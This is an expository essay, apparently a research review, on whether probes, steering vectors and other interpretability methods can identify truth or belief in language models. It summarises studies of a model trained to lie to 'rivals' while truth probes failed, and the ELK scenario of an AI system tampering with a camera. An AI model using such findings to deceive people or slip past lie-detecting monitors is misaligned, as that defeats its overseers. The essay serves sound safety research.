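*y*₁ = *a*₁ + *a*₃ and *y*₂ = *a*₂.

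Adding (1, 0, 0) to the activations raises *y*₁ by 1 and leaves *y*₂ unchanged. Adding (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to the first vector, does the same, and so does adding (5, 0, −4). Any two of these vectors differ by a multiple of (1, 0, −1), which has no effect on the later layers. Experiments on the output therefore cannot show which vector is the right one, just as a growth curve cannot separate the rates at which cells multiply and migrate.

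However, the weights show that the network uses *a*₁ + *a*₃. The rows determine the information that the later layers use, even though the steering vector that a researcher should add is not identifiable. If the target is that information, the ambiguity does no harm, because all the equivalent vectors change the sum by the same amount.

The example also shows why a successful probe may have found something the network doesn't use. Suppose *a*₁ is 1 for true statements and *a*₃ is 1 for statements that Alice agrees with, and both are otherwise 0. A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) detects truth perfectly. But the later layers use only *a*₁ + *a*₃, which is 1 both for a true statement that Alice rejects and for a false one that she accepts.

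### The evidence on steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and added it at a middle layer. They then repeated the experiment after adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector. Automatic classifiers scored how strongly the replies to 100 new prompts showed the trait.

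The extra vector made little difference to the scores. The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. *d* averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen over 10 random vectors per trait.

They also compared each steering vector with the direction along which the activations for the same prompts varied most. In the most extreme case, sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, but *d* was only 0.19. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two vectors would also give similar scores if neither had much effect.

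Outputs can score similarly on one trait and still differ. The researchers also measured how far each vector moved the logits, the scores from which the model chooses its next word. If the perpendicular vectors had no effect on the later layers, like (1, 0, −1) in the example, they would not have moved the logits. In Qwen they moved the logits 85 to 105 per cent as far as the steering vector did, and in Llama 54 to 84 per cent.

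Venkatesh and Kurapath compared these numbers with a control that replaced the steering vector with a random one of the same length. Adding a perpendicular vector moved the logits 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as this replacement did. But the replacement changes the activations about √2 times as much, because it removes one vector and adds a nearly perpendicular one of equal length. The ratio would therefore be about 0.71 even if the later layers responded equally to every direction. Qwen's ratios are between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower, mainly because its steering vectors move the logits further than other directions do, which suggests that its later layers are especially sensitive to those vectors.

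Their estimate of how many directions the network ignores has a similar weakness. They recorded activations for 200 prompts and found that these varied appreciably in only 57 to 63 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. If each prompt contributes one activation vector, the activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions in any network. Low variation also doesn't show that the network ignores a direction. In the example, *a*₃ might be constant in every text a researcher tries, yet the later layers would still respond if it changed. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that the later layers ignore.

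When the test prompts resembled those used to compute the steering vector, truthfulness and agreeableness were exceptions, with *d* at about 0.7. The exception for truthfulness matters for the search for truth. The researchers attribute both exceptions to greater variance in the classifier scores for these traits, but for a given difference between averages, more variance makes *d* smaller. The experiments support the modest claim that a steering vector can change a good deal without much effect on a measured trait, but they do not show that real models ignore most directions.

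### Nonlinear networks

In the three-dimensional example, the later layers read the same two rows for every text, but in a nonlinear network, what they read can depend on the text. Suppose they compute the product *a*₁*a*₂. The derivative with respect to *a*₁ is *a*₂, so a small increase in *a*₁ raises the output when *a*₂ is 1, lowers it when *a*₂ is −1 and has no effect when *a*₂ is 0. A direction that has no effect on the output for one text may therefore affect it for another.

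This leaves a gap in Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof. They define two steering vectors as equivalent if both produce the same output for every prompt at every strength, and they construct equivalent vectors from directions in which the output's derivative is zero. They say the proof holds only where a steering vector's effect is approximately linear. Even there, the proof needs a single direction whose derivative is zero for every prompt, and a real network might not have one.

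Nonlinear steps can also make the answer more definite. In the example, the rows determine *y*₁ and *y*₂, but their sum and difference carry the same information. Suppose the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, as it does in many networks. If *y*₁ = 3 and *y*₂ = −1, the step changes them to 3 and 0, but it would leave their sum and difference, 2 and 4, unchanged. The two descriptions are therefore no longer interchangeable, and the weights and the nonlinear step together single out *y*₁ and *y*₂. A real layer may have thousands of such rows, though, and there is no guarantee that any of them corresponds to truth.

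*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses derivatives to single out variables in large models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model produces then or later. The researchers average these derivatives over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts to find what an activation disposes the model to say generally, not only in one sentence. This gives one direction for each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary.

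To test whether these directions matter more than others, the researchers split the full activation vector for a concept into two parts. The first was the best approximation by a combination of 16 lens directions, which typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. The second was the remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and swapped the concept it had chosen for another. Swapping the lens part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for the remainder scaled to the same size. When they also prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

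This is good evidence that the computation can treat parts of the activations differently even when they all carry information about a concept. A probe could be accurate using the other 93 per cent, but the model's report would depend mostly on the part the probe did not use. The theorem's observer cannot run an equivalent experiment.

The lens leaves some ambiguity because there are more lens directions than activations, so the same vector can be decomposed into them in many ways. The researchers, too, rely on a preference for sparse solutions to choose one. They allow only a small number of directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights, and they call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary.

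The method also finds only variables that dispose a model to say a particular word. In one test, the model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but the word "past" did not appear among the leading lens directions until the researchers asked it when the events took place. The model had used the tense without representing it in a form that the lens detects, and it might use truth in the same way.

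### Alignments that fit any network

Another approach is to form a hypothesis about how the network solves a task and test it with interventions. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm uses a variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other person's name. If the network works like this, some part of its activations should correspond to the variable. Replacing that part with its value from a sentence in which the first person is the giver should make the network output "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

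To carry out the swap, researchers need an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if this map can be any invertible function. They prove that every algorithm that solves the task then fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

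- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every possible output can result from some activations at each layer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions make this possible. If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations contain the whole input, so an unrestricted map can compute any variable from them and place it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the inverse of the map can turn the new combination of coordinates into whatever activations make the network produce the required output. The inverse map plays the same role as the rival decoder in the disentanglement proof. Although the network stays fixed, the researcher's choice of map can compensate for a wrong hypothesis about it.

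Sutter and colleagues found that training can find such maps. Their nonlinear alignment maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on the task with the names when the language models' weights were random. These networks had learned nothing, so the maps must have supplied the algorithm. The maps could also align the algorithm with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters that never learned the task.

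By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps on the largest model, with 410 million parameters, rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that allowing only linear maps prevents much of the problem, but Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal argument for it. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the network, so they too may have learned some of the task.

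Testing on new examples also helps. The nonlinear maps did poorly when the test sentences contained names absent from training, which shows that they had partly memorized the training names. Like the CCS theorems, this theorem guarantees only that a perfect solution exists, not that researchers can learn it from a limited number of examples.

Applied to truth, the theorem means that an unrestricted alignment map could support conflicting hypotheses. Suppose a model answers questions on which common opinion is always right. One algorithm works out what is true and reports it, while another works out what most people believe and reports that. Both give the same answers as the model, so an unrestricted map could align either with the network. Questions on which common opinion is wrong would distinguish the algorithms, because their answers would differ.

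### Several explanations of one small network

Even without flexible maps, complete access to a network's computation can leave several explanations possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to list possible explanations exhaustively.

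The network had 85 circuits, parts that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. A second search began instead with two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for neurons whose values could stand for the algorithms' internal variables. Both algorithms fitted, and together they had 159 perfect alignments with the network.

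One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. If we call 0 "off" and the other values "on", the neuron computes OR. If we call only 2 "on", it computes AND. The weights and activations are the same in both cases, and only the rule for labeling activations "on" or "off" has changed.

Redundancy can produce several circuits that each reproduce the network's answers. If two branches each compute the right answer and the network adds their outputs, deleting either one causes no error. Each branch alone is a perfect circuit, but the intact network uses both. The weights show how the network combines them, as with *a*₁ + *a*₃. The ambiguity comes from asking for a simpler account than the full computation and accepting every account that reproduces the answers.

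Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because less of the network was redundant. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

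These are still toy networks, and language models have to do far more with their neurons. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale but argue that somebody would have to show it. They also question whether a unique explanation is always necessary, since several may be equally useful for predicting or controlling a network. Any of these explanations would be enough for someone who only wants to make a model more polite. But someone who wants to know whether a network uses truth or Alice's opinion would still need to tell the two explanations apart if both fit the texts tested so far and would give different predictions elsewhere.

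### Stating what the evidence identifies

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers who claim to have found something inside a network state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the alternatives their evidence cannot distinguish. They also separate claims about correlation, about the average effect of an intervention, and about what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for a weaker kind of claim does not establish a stronger one.

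A probe that predicts truth is evidence that the model's activations correlate with truth. If adding the probe's direction to those activations makes the model accept false statements, that is evidence that the intervention has this effect on the statements tested. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle. To show that it is also a variable in the network's own computation, researchers would need further evidence, such as similar effects in new kinds of text and little effect on unrelated behaviour.

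In a pilot study of 50 papers, they found that the wording of roughly half of 186 claims could suggest more than the method had established. They call these mismatches potential because words such as "encodes" can have a weaker meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined 10 papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions needed to identify what the paper claimed to have found. They selected those papers deliberately, but two people who coded a set of 30 also found no such sections.

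According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation that keeps the two classes linearly separable. Steering may require the right group of dimensions, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual variable. A representation that is still entangled in the disentanglement theorem's sense could therefore be enough to detect false statements.

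## Why recovering the variables does not tell you which one is truth

Even a perfectly disentangled representation may not be enough to detect false statements. Suppose a method gave every feature in a language model its own coordinate. One coordinate might track whether a statement is true, another whether most people believe it, and a third whether a character in the text believes it. The method would have solved the disentanglement problem, but its output would not show which coordinate is which.

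### Truth, a feature that tracks it, and belief

The search for truth has three possible targets: whether a statement is true, a feature of the activations that tracks whether it is true, and what the network believes. These usually agree, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a language model advises visitors to a town, and one feature in its activations records whether the town's guidebook supports a statement. The guidebook is almost always right, so a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones could learn to detect this feature. But the guidebook has two mistakes. It gives the museum's opening time as nine instead of ten, and every website has copied the misprint. It also lists the old bridge as open, but the model's data includes newer reports, and the model sends visitors another way.

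| Statement | Is it true? | Does the guidebook feature mark it as true? | Does the model act as if it were true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at nine | No | Yes | Yes |
| The old bridge is closed | Yes | No | Yes |

If we take the last column as a rough guide to the model's beliefs, the two statements are enough to distinguish all three targets. A model that told a visitor the museum opens at nine would be mistaken, but one that said the bridge was open would be saying something it believed was false. A lie detector therefore needs the last column, and labels provide only the first. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows.

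### Reordering as the remaining problem

Theorems about disentanglement usually count a method as successful if it recovers the factors in any order and with either sign. With two factors, this allows eight answers, because there are two possible orders and four combinations of signs. The ambiguity matters little for pictures, because anyone can change one coordinate, see a square in the picture move, and label that coordinate "position".

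Even after disentanglement succeeds, a search for truth still has to determine which coordinate represents truth and which sign means "true". In the disentanglement proof, the rivals to the true variables are scrambled combinations of position and size that no setting in the original drawing program controls. In a language model, however, a rival to truth such as common opinion can be a real feature, which the network computes because it helps to predict text. A better disentanglement method would give this rival a cleaner coordinate, not remove it.

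Choosing the truth coordinate is easy if the other features have nothing to do with truth. Suppose a network has 4,096 yes-or-no features, one of which is truth. Each could have either sign, so there are 8,192 candidates. If half of the test statements are true, a feature unrelated to truth agrees with each label half of the time, and the chance that it agrees with 20 labels in a row is 1 in 2²⁰. The chance that any of the candidates does so by luck is at most 8,192/2²⁰, or about 0.8 per cent, so 20 labelled statements would be enough. Features that agree with truth most of the time, such as common opinion, are harder to rule out.

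### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a rival that may agree with every label people can provide. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera video and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looked fine although the diamond was gone. To predict such a video accurately, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so information about it should be present somewhere in its computation.

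To get at this information, researchers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from the predictor's internal state. They would train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two kinds of reporter would give the right answers in these cases:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own variables into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the reporter finds the diamond and checks whether its position is inside the vault.
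- The human simulator uses only the video and the planned actions, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, because they give the same answers in training. When a plan involves tampering that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

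Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would translate honestly in hard ones, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. But they want a training method that works in the worst case, and the labels do not guarantee that training will produce an honest translator rather than the human simulator.

In the disentanglement problem, a few labels can rule out a rival pair of factors. Researchers trying to find what a network knows also have labels, as well as full access to the network, and they know exactly what they mean by "the diamond is in the vault". But they have no labels for the cases where the two reporters disagree.

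Further requirements may not help. The human simulator ignores everything in the predictor except the video and the actions, so researchers might reward answers that also vary with the rest of the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would pass this test without being honest. It uses the internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video. Its answers then change with the state but reveal nothing the predictor has worked out.

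### Burns's argument that the candidates are few

Burns accepted that a language model with superhuman knowledge would probably represent both what it believes and what people would say. But he expected it to represent only a handful of such truth-like features consistently. For example, computing whether Bill Gates would agree with each statement in the input would be of little use unless the prompt asked for it. Researchers could then list the candidates by running a method like CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a feature that obeys the same logic but is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Burns usually imagined that they would need another 1 to 3 bits of information to choose among the remaining two to eight candidates.

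He also suggested a way to get one of these bits without labels. On questions too hard for any person, a feature that represents human opinion should be close to 50/50, while the model's own belief should be a confident "true" or "false".

Farquhar and colleagues disagree that there would be few candidates. Language models can represent many features, and a model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, including their superstitions. As with Alice's opinions, requiring more logical consistency would not necessarily exclude these beliefs.

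Burns's test would also fail to rule out some of these features. People are often confident about questions they can't answer, so a feature for a superstition might give a definite "true" where a feature for cautious opinion would give 50/50. A model could also represent an imagined expert who knows as much as the model does and is as confident on hard questions, but is wrong about one important point.

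### How many labels the choice requires

The number of candidates matters less than either side's argument suggests. Suppose there are *K* wrong candidates, each of which disagrees with truth on a share *ε* of questions, and a researcher rejects any candidate that gets even one labelled question wrong. A particular wrong candidate survives one question with probability 1 − *ε* and survives *n* questions with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one survives is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, so

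P(a wrong candidate survives) ≤ *K*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

With a million candidates that each disagree with truth on 10 per cent of questions, 175 labels give 1,000,000 × 0.9¹⁷⁵, or about 0.0098. The chance that a wrong candidate survives is therefore just under 1 per cent. With 174 labels, the bound would still be slightly above 1 per cent. Only 110 labels are needed for a thousand candidates, and 241 for a billion, because each tenfold increase adds about 22. The share of questions on which the candidates disagree with truth has a much larger effect:

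| Disagreement with truth | Labels needed for a million candidates |
|---|---|
| 50% of questions | 27 |
| 10% | 175 |
| 1% | 1,833 |
| 0.1% | 18,412 |
| None of the questions people can check | No number is enough |

The calculation assumes that the researcher draws the questions independently from the population the percentages describe. If the questions come in groups of 10 rewordings, and each candidate gets either all or none of a group right, the researcher needs 175 groups, or 1,750 questions. The candidates do not have to be independent of each other, but the researcher must fix the list of candidates before looking at the labels.

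It also assumes that the labels are correct. If 1 per cent are wrong at random, the true feature has about a 17 per cent chance of agreeing with all 175. The researcher would then have to tolerate some errors, and a human simulator that reproduced the labellers' mistakes would score better than the true feature.

The usual way of choosing test statements tends to produce the case in the last row of the table, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Researchers need settled and unambiguous facts, so they leave out claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". But on settled facts, truth coincides with properties such as "true and easily verifiable online" and "accepted by the scientific community". "True and easily verifiable online" differs from truth only on true statements that are hard to verify, and these are the ones researchers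 find difficult to label. A candidate might disagree with truth on 30 per cent of such statements and still pass every test.

The main disagreement should therefore be about how the candidates behave rather than how many there are. Burns's programme could still work with a million simulated believers if each is wrong about something people can check, although it would need some labels. But if even one is wrong only about things people cannot check, a short list of candidates would not solve the problem.

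### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game so that two candidates agree on all the training data. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1, and then someone asks for its value. The model should give the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, which the prompt assigns to 0 and 1 anew on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting the letter.

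| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who wants a truth probe might train it only on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to be honest. In these conversations the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so training a probe on either one produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing".

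The measure is AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen trial labeled 1 than to one labeled 0. Guessing gives 0.5. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the secret bit, so labeling trials by one instead of the other swaps the two groups. A probe with an AUROC of *a* for truth therefore has an AUROC of exactly 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

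Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and it then gave the false answer in every rival trial tested. The probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth in the final layer over three training runs, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be recovered from them. A researcher who saw only the first probe's score for truth could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

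Agreement in training does not determine whether a probe will follow truth. Two other models gave every rival the same answer regardless of the secret bit, yet probes trained on ally trials still followed truth fairly well, scoring 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which was instructed to deceive rivals but had no special training. One probe was trained on conversations with the same instructions as the test, and the other on conversations with different instructions. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally trials, so ordinary validation would not have revealed that they scored 0.080 and 0.986 for truth on the same rival trials.

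The two candidates agree on every ally trial and disagree on every rival trial, so if they were the only options, one labelled rival trial would be enough to choose between them. But someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught deceiving anyone may not have such a trial.

The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Training on both kinds of trial added labels from rival trials, but it also raised the number of examples from about 350 to about 700, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal amounts of data. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the successful probe may be detecting a copy retained from the prompt rather than something the model worked out.

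A second version of the game partly addresses this limitation by giving the sizes of two queues, such as 74 and 21, and a rule for computing the bit from them. In one instructed version of Gemma, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model first had to compute the bit. But none of the models tested reliably deceived rivals in this version, so it does not reproduce the main result.

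A perfect truth probe may still find a variable that has little effect on the model's answer. When Jayabahu added the successful probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful at the strengths tested. A much stronger intervention changed many answers in a Qwen model, but it may only have favoured one answer over the other. The probe's success therefore shows that the secret bit can be read from the activations, but it does not establish what the model believes.

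### Whether the network has a belief to find

The disentanglement theorem assumes that definite factors produced the data. The program drew each square at a particular position and size, even if nobody can find out what they were. There might be no comparable fact about what a language model believes.

A base model is trained only to predict text. It should continue an astronomy textbook as an astronomer would and a horoscope as an astrologer would. Representing what each writer believes would help with this, but the model doesn't obviously need another variable for its own opinion. What looks like its knowledge might be spread across many simulated writers, with no single variable that counts as belief.

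Base models may still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein object to the argument that a system trained only to predict text cannot track truth. They argue that tracking truth may help it predict text, and note that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet we track the truth about some things. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the debate by saying that they want to access whatever in the weights causes successful predictions. But that cause could be spread across many features, none of which marks statements as true or false.

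Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a representation is like a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives consistent answers when a statement is reworded, negated or combined with others.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model uses it as a belief when producing its output.

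Coherence rules out many candidates but cannot single out truth. Three logically unrelated statements can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" into 256 statements with different meanings. There are 2²⁵⁶ ways to label these as true or false, but only eight are fully coherent, one for each way the three original statements could be true or false. Adding logical constraints cannot reduce the eight to one, because each describes a possible world. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point when they list "true at world *w*" among the properties that satisfy coherence, where *w* could be any possible world, such as the world of a consistent novel.

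Accuracy connects the representation to the actual world, but only through questions people can check. Uniformity helps extend that connection to other subjects. However, Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement and cite weak evidence against it, including different truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences about cities.

Use is the criterion most closely related to belief, and interventions can test it. In one of their examples, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it recommends the newspaper instead, that is evidence it was using the representation. But a belief affects behaviour only in combination with other things. More accurate beliefs make an honest model more truthful and a deceptive one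 better at deceiving, so researchers would need to understand much of the model's overall algorithm to predict an intervention's effect.

Several representations could meet all four criteria to a similar degree. A feature representing well-informed human opinion would be accurate on checkable questions, fairly coherent, readable across subjects and useful for predicting text. The criteria give no way to choose between a feature that is slightly more coherent and one that the model uses slightly more. It might also be that no representation meets them, in which case Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very helpful to describe the model as having beliefs.

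*Are language models rational?* (2024) suggests another way to distinguish belief from similar states, arguing that a belief is defective if it is not true. A representation of Alice's opinion, by contrast, is correct if it matches what Alice thinks, even when she is wrong. This difference is clear in principle but hard to apply to a base model, because training penalizes both kinds of error only when they lead to bad predictions of text.

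Defining belief by behaviour would avoid the search through the activations. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a definition like this, in which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked. But this is of little use for finding lies, because a model that told everyone the same lie would count as believing it.

### Too little evidence or no fact of the matter

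Chalmers (2025) stresses in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding a representation of a claim in a network is not enough to show that the network believes it, because a system can also suppose a claim for the sake of argument or have it as a goal. For example, a system might represent that banks often deny loans to members of a certain group. It matters a great deal whether the system believes this or is trying to bring it about.

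Chalmers says that most theories of mental content draw on two ideas, information and use. According to the first, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. Probes rely on this idea. According to the second, a state represents something because of its effects on later processing and behaviour, which interventions test. He reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone. Theories based on information work less well for abstract concepts, and theories based on use often leave several interpretations open.

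The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that translation faces a deeper problem than limited evidence. Limited evidence may leave us unable to decide between two physical theories even though one of them is true. A linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past could translate the word as "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and could make either translation fit everything the speakers would ever say by adjusting the translations of other words. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right. These adjustments work much like the rival decoder in the disentanglement proof, but in that proof one of the two decoders really did produce the pictures.

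The latent factors are therefore uncertain because researchers have too little evidence, and looking at the drawing program would settle what they are. Researchers who want to know what a language model believes may also start with too little evidence, for instance when they have activations from only one layer. But even full access to the network does not determine which function of its activations counts as belief. Any remaining disagreement may be about something outside the network or about the meaning of "belief", and there may be no fact that settles it.

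Facts outside the network could help identify which variable represents truth. On some theories, what a state represents depends on the conditions in which it developed, which for a language model would include its training data. If that data contained many cases in which common opinion was wrong, researchers could check whether a feature had tracked truth or common opinion in those cases. But if the two always agreed in training, these theories would leave the same ambiguity as a probe trained only on cases where they agree.

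Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which is the real one are at least partly verbal. He suggests that researchers define new categories suited to AI systems instead of using the ordinary ones. Researchers building a lie detector, for example, might look for a variable that the later layers copy when the model answers an ally and reverse when it answers a rival. Whether a network contains such a variable is an empirical question, even if there is no fact about whether the variable is "really" a belief.

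Chalmers suggests that when the answer depends on the prompt, the model makes different judgements at different times, so there may be no single belief for a probe to recover. This need not affect every question. The model in the town example reports that the old bridge is closed and plans routes accordingly, so it might count as believing this under every reasonable definition of belief. What it believes about a question it answers differently each time might depend on the definition. A probe could then be right or wrong about the bridge, even if nothing would make it right or wrong about the other question.

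## Whether real networks have enough structure to make the theorem irrelevant

The disentanglement theorem applies to every possible decoder, including ones that no training process would produce. Its proof shows that alternatives to the true factors exist, but not that a trained network will contain one. Someone could therefore object that real networks are too structured for the theorem to matter much.

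This objection claims both that training leads to roughly the same solution every time and that this solution is the one researchers want. Each claim needs its own evidence, because training could consistently reach the wrong solution, just as ten thermometers with the same misprinted scale would agree on the wrong temperature.

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines both claims precisely. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces it, up to harmless differences and a small error. It is structurally identifiable if every such run recovers the factors that generated the data. Runs that recover the factors also agree with each other, because two representations that are both close to the truth are close to each other. But runs can agree without recovering the factors,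 as the thermometers do.

### The study of 12,000 models

In 2019 the evidence on disentanglement supported neither claim. Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using six settings of each method and 50 random starting points, and scored each model against the known factors. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in the scores, and method and setting together explained 59 per cent. The rest came from the random starting point, so a model with a bad setting could outscore one with a good setting if it had a luckier start. Neither low training loss nor accurate reconstructions reliably identified the good models.

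Some of these models did disentangle the factors well, and Zietlow, Rolinek and Martius (2021) explained why in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for (Beta-)VAE Based Architectures*. Variational autoencoders tend to line up their coordinates with the directions in which the data vary most, much as PCA does. In the standard data sets, these directions happened to match the latent factors. Zietlow and colleagues altered each picture slightly to remove this match while preserving all the factors. The leading methods based on variational autoencoders then failed to disentangle the factors, but a method without this tendency did as well as before.

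We could change the pictures of squares in a similar way by adding a faint pattern whose brightness depends on position plus size. A person would still see where each square is and how large it is, but a method that looks for variance would be biased towards the sum. So the methods had a consistent bias, but it led to the right factors only because of a convenient feature of the data.

### A theorem about agreement between training runs

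Nelson and colleagues prove that training runs must nearly agree if the decoder does not distort distances much. Take an autoencoder, whose encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers and whose decoder turns the list back into a picture. Suppose two training runs end up with the same output for every picture. To convert one run's list into the other's, we can apply the decoder from the first run and then undo the decoder from the second. If neither decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by more than a factor of 1 + *L*, the conversion changes them by at most (1 + *L*)². When *L* is small, the conversion nearly preserves distances, so it must be close to a combination of rotations, reflections and shifts. Nelson and colleagues bound the remaining error by

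ε = *c*_D √(2*L* + *L*²) Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between two points in the representation and *c*_D is a constant that does not depend on the model. The expression under the root is (1 + *L*)² − 1.

A limit on distortion rules out the rival factors that we built for the square. When position and size are both 0.999, a small change in size changes the second rival factor about 84 times as much. If two decoders both have *L* = 0.1, that ratio can be at most 1.21.

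The guarantee weakens quickly as distortion grows. When *L* = 0.01, the permitted error is already 14 per cent of *c*_D × Δ, and when *L* = 0.1, it is 46 per cent. *L* is also hard to measure for a large network, as the researchers acknowledge, but they point out that several common training techniques, such as penalizing large weights, tend to keep distortion low.

The theorem makes almost no assumptions about how the data arose, so it cannot guarantee that the runs agree on the true factors. To get that guarantee, Nelson and colleagues assume that the factors are independent and not Gaussian, and that the process that turns them into data nearly preserves distances. They also require the autoencoder to reconstruct its inputs perfectly. Linear ICA can then remove the remaining rotation and approximately recover the factors. These assumptions are inductive biases, so the result is compatible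 with the disentanglement theorem.

The researchers use a white square of varying position and size as an example of such a process. Moving or enlarging a square changes more pixels when the square is large, so the drawing program distorts distances. If the largest squares are twice as wide as the smallest, their analysis gives a distortion factor of √2. The expression under the root is then 1, and the permitted error is *c*_D times the full width of the representation. Unless *c*_D is small, even this simple program distorts distances too much for the theorem to give a strong guarantee.

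### How closely trained models agree

To test the theorem, the researchers trained pairs of small autoencoders that compress images of handwritten digits into two numbers. The less the decoders distorted distances, the more closely the two in each pair agreed, and with very little distortion they agreed almost completely. But the decoders that distorted distances least also reproduced the digits less accurately. Agreement can therefore come from limiting what a model can do, so it does not show that the model is good.

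For larger models, they measured the average distance between two independently trained copies' representations of the same input. The table gives this distance as a share of the largest distance between any two representations. Pythia-160M is a small language model and ResNet-18 is an image classifier.

| How the researchers lined up the two copies | Pythia-160M | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the coordinates and changing signs | 0.219 | 0.382 |
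| ICA on each copy, then reordering and changing signs | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Best rotation and overall scaling | 0.150 | 0.206 |
| Best linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

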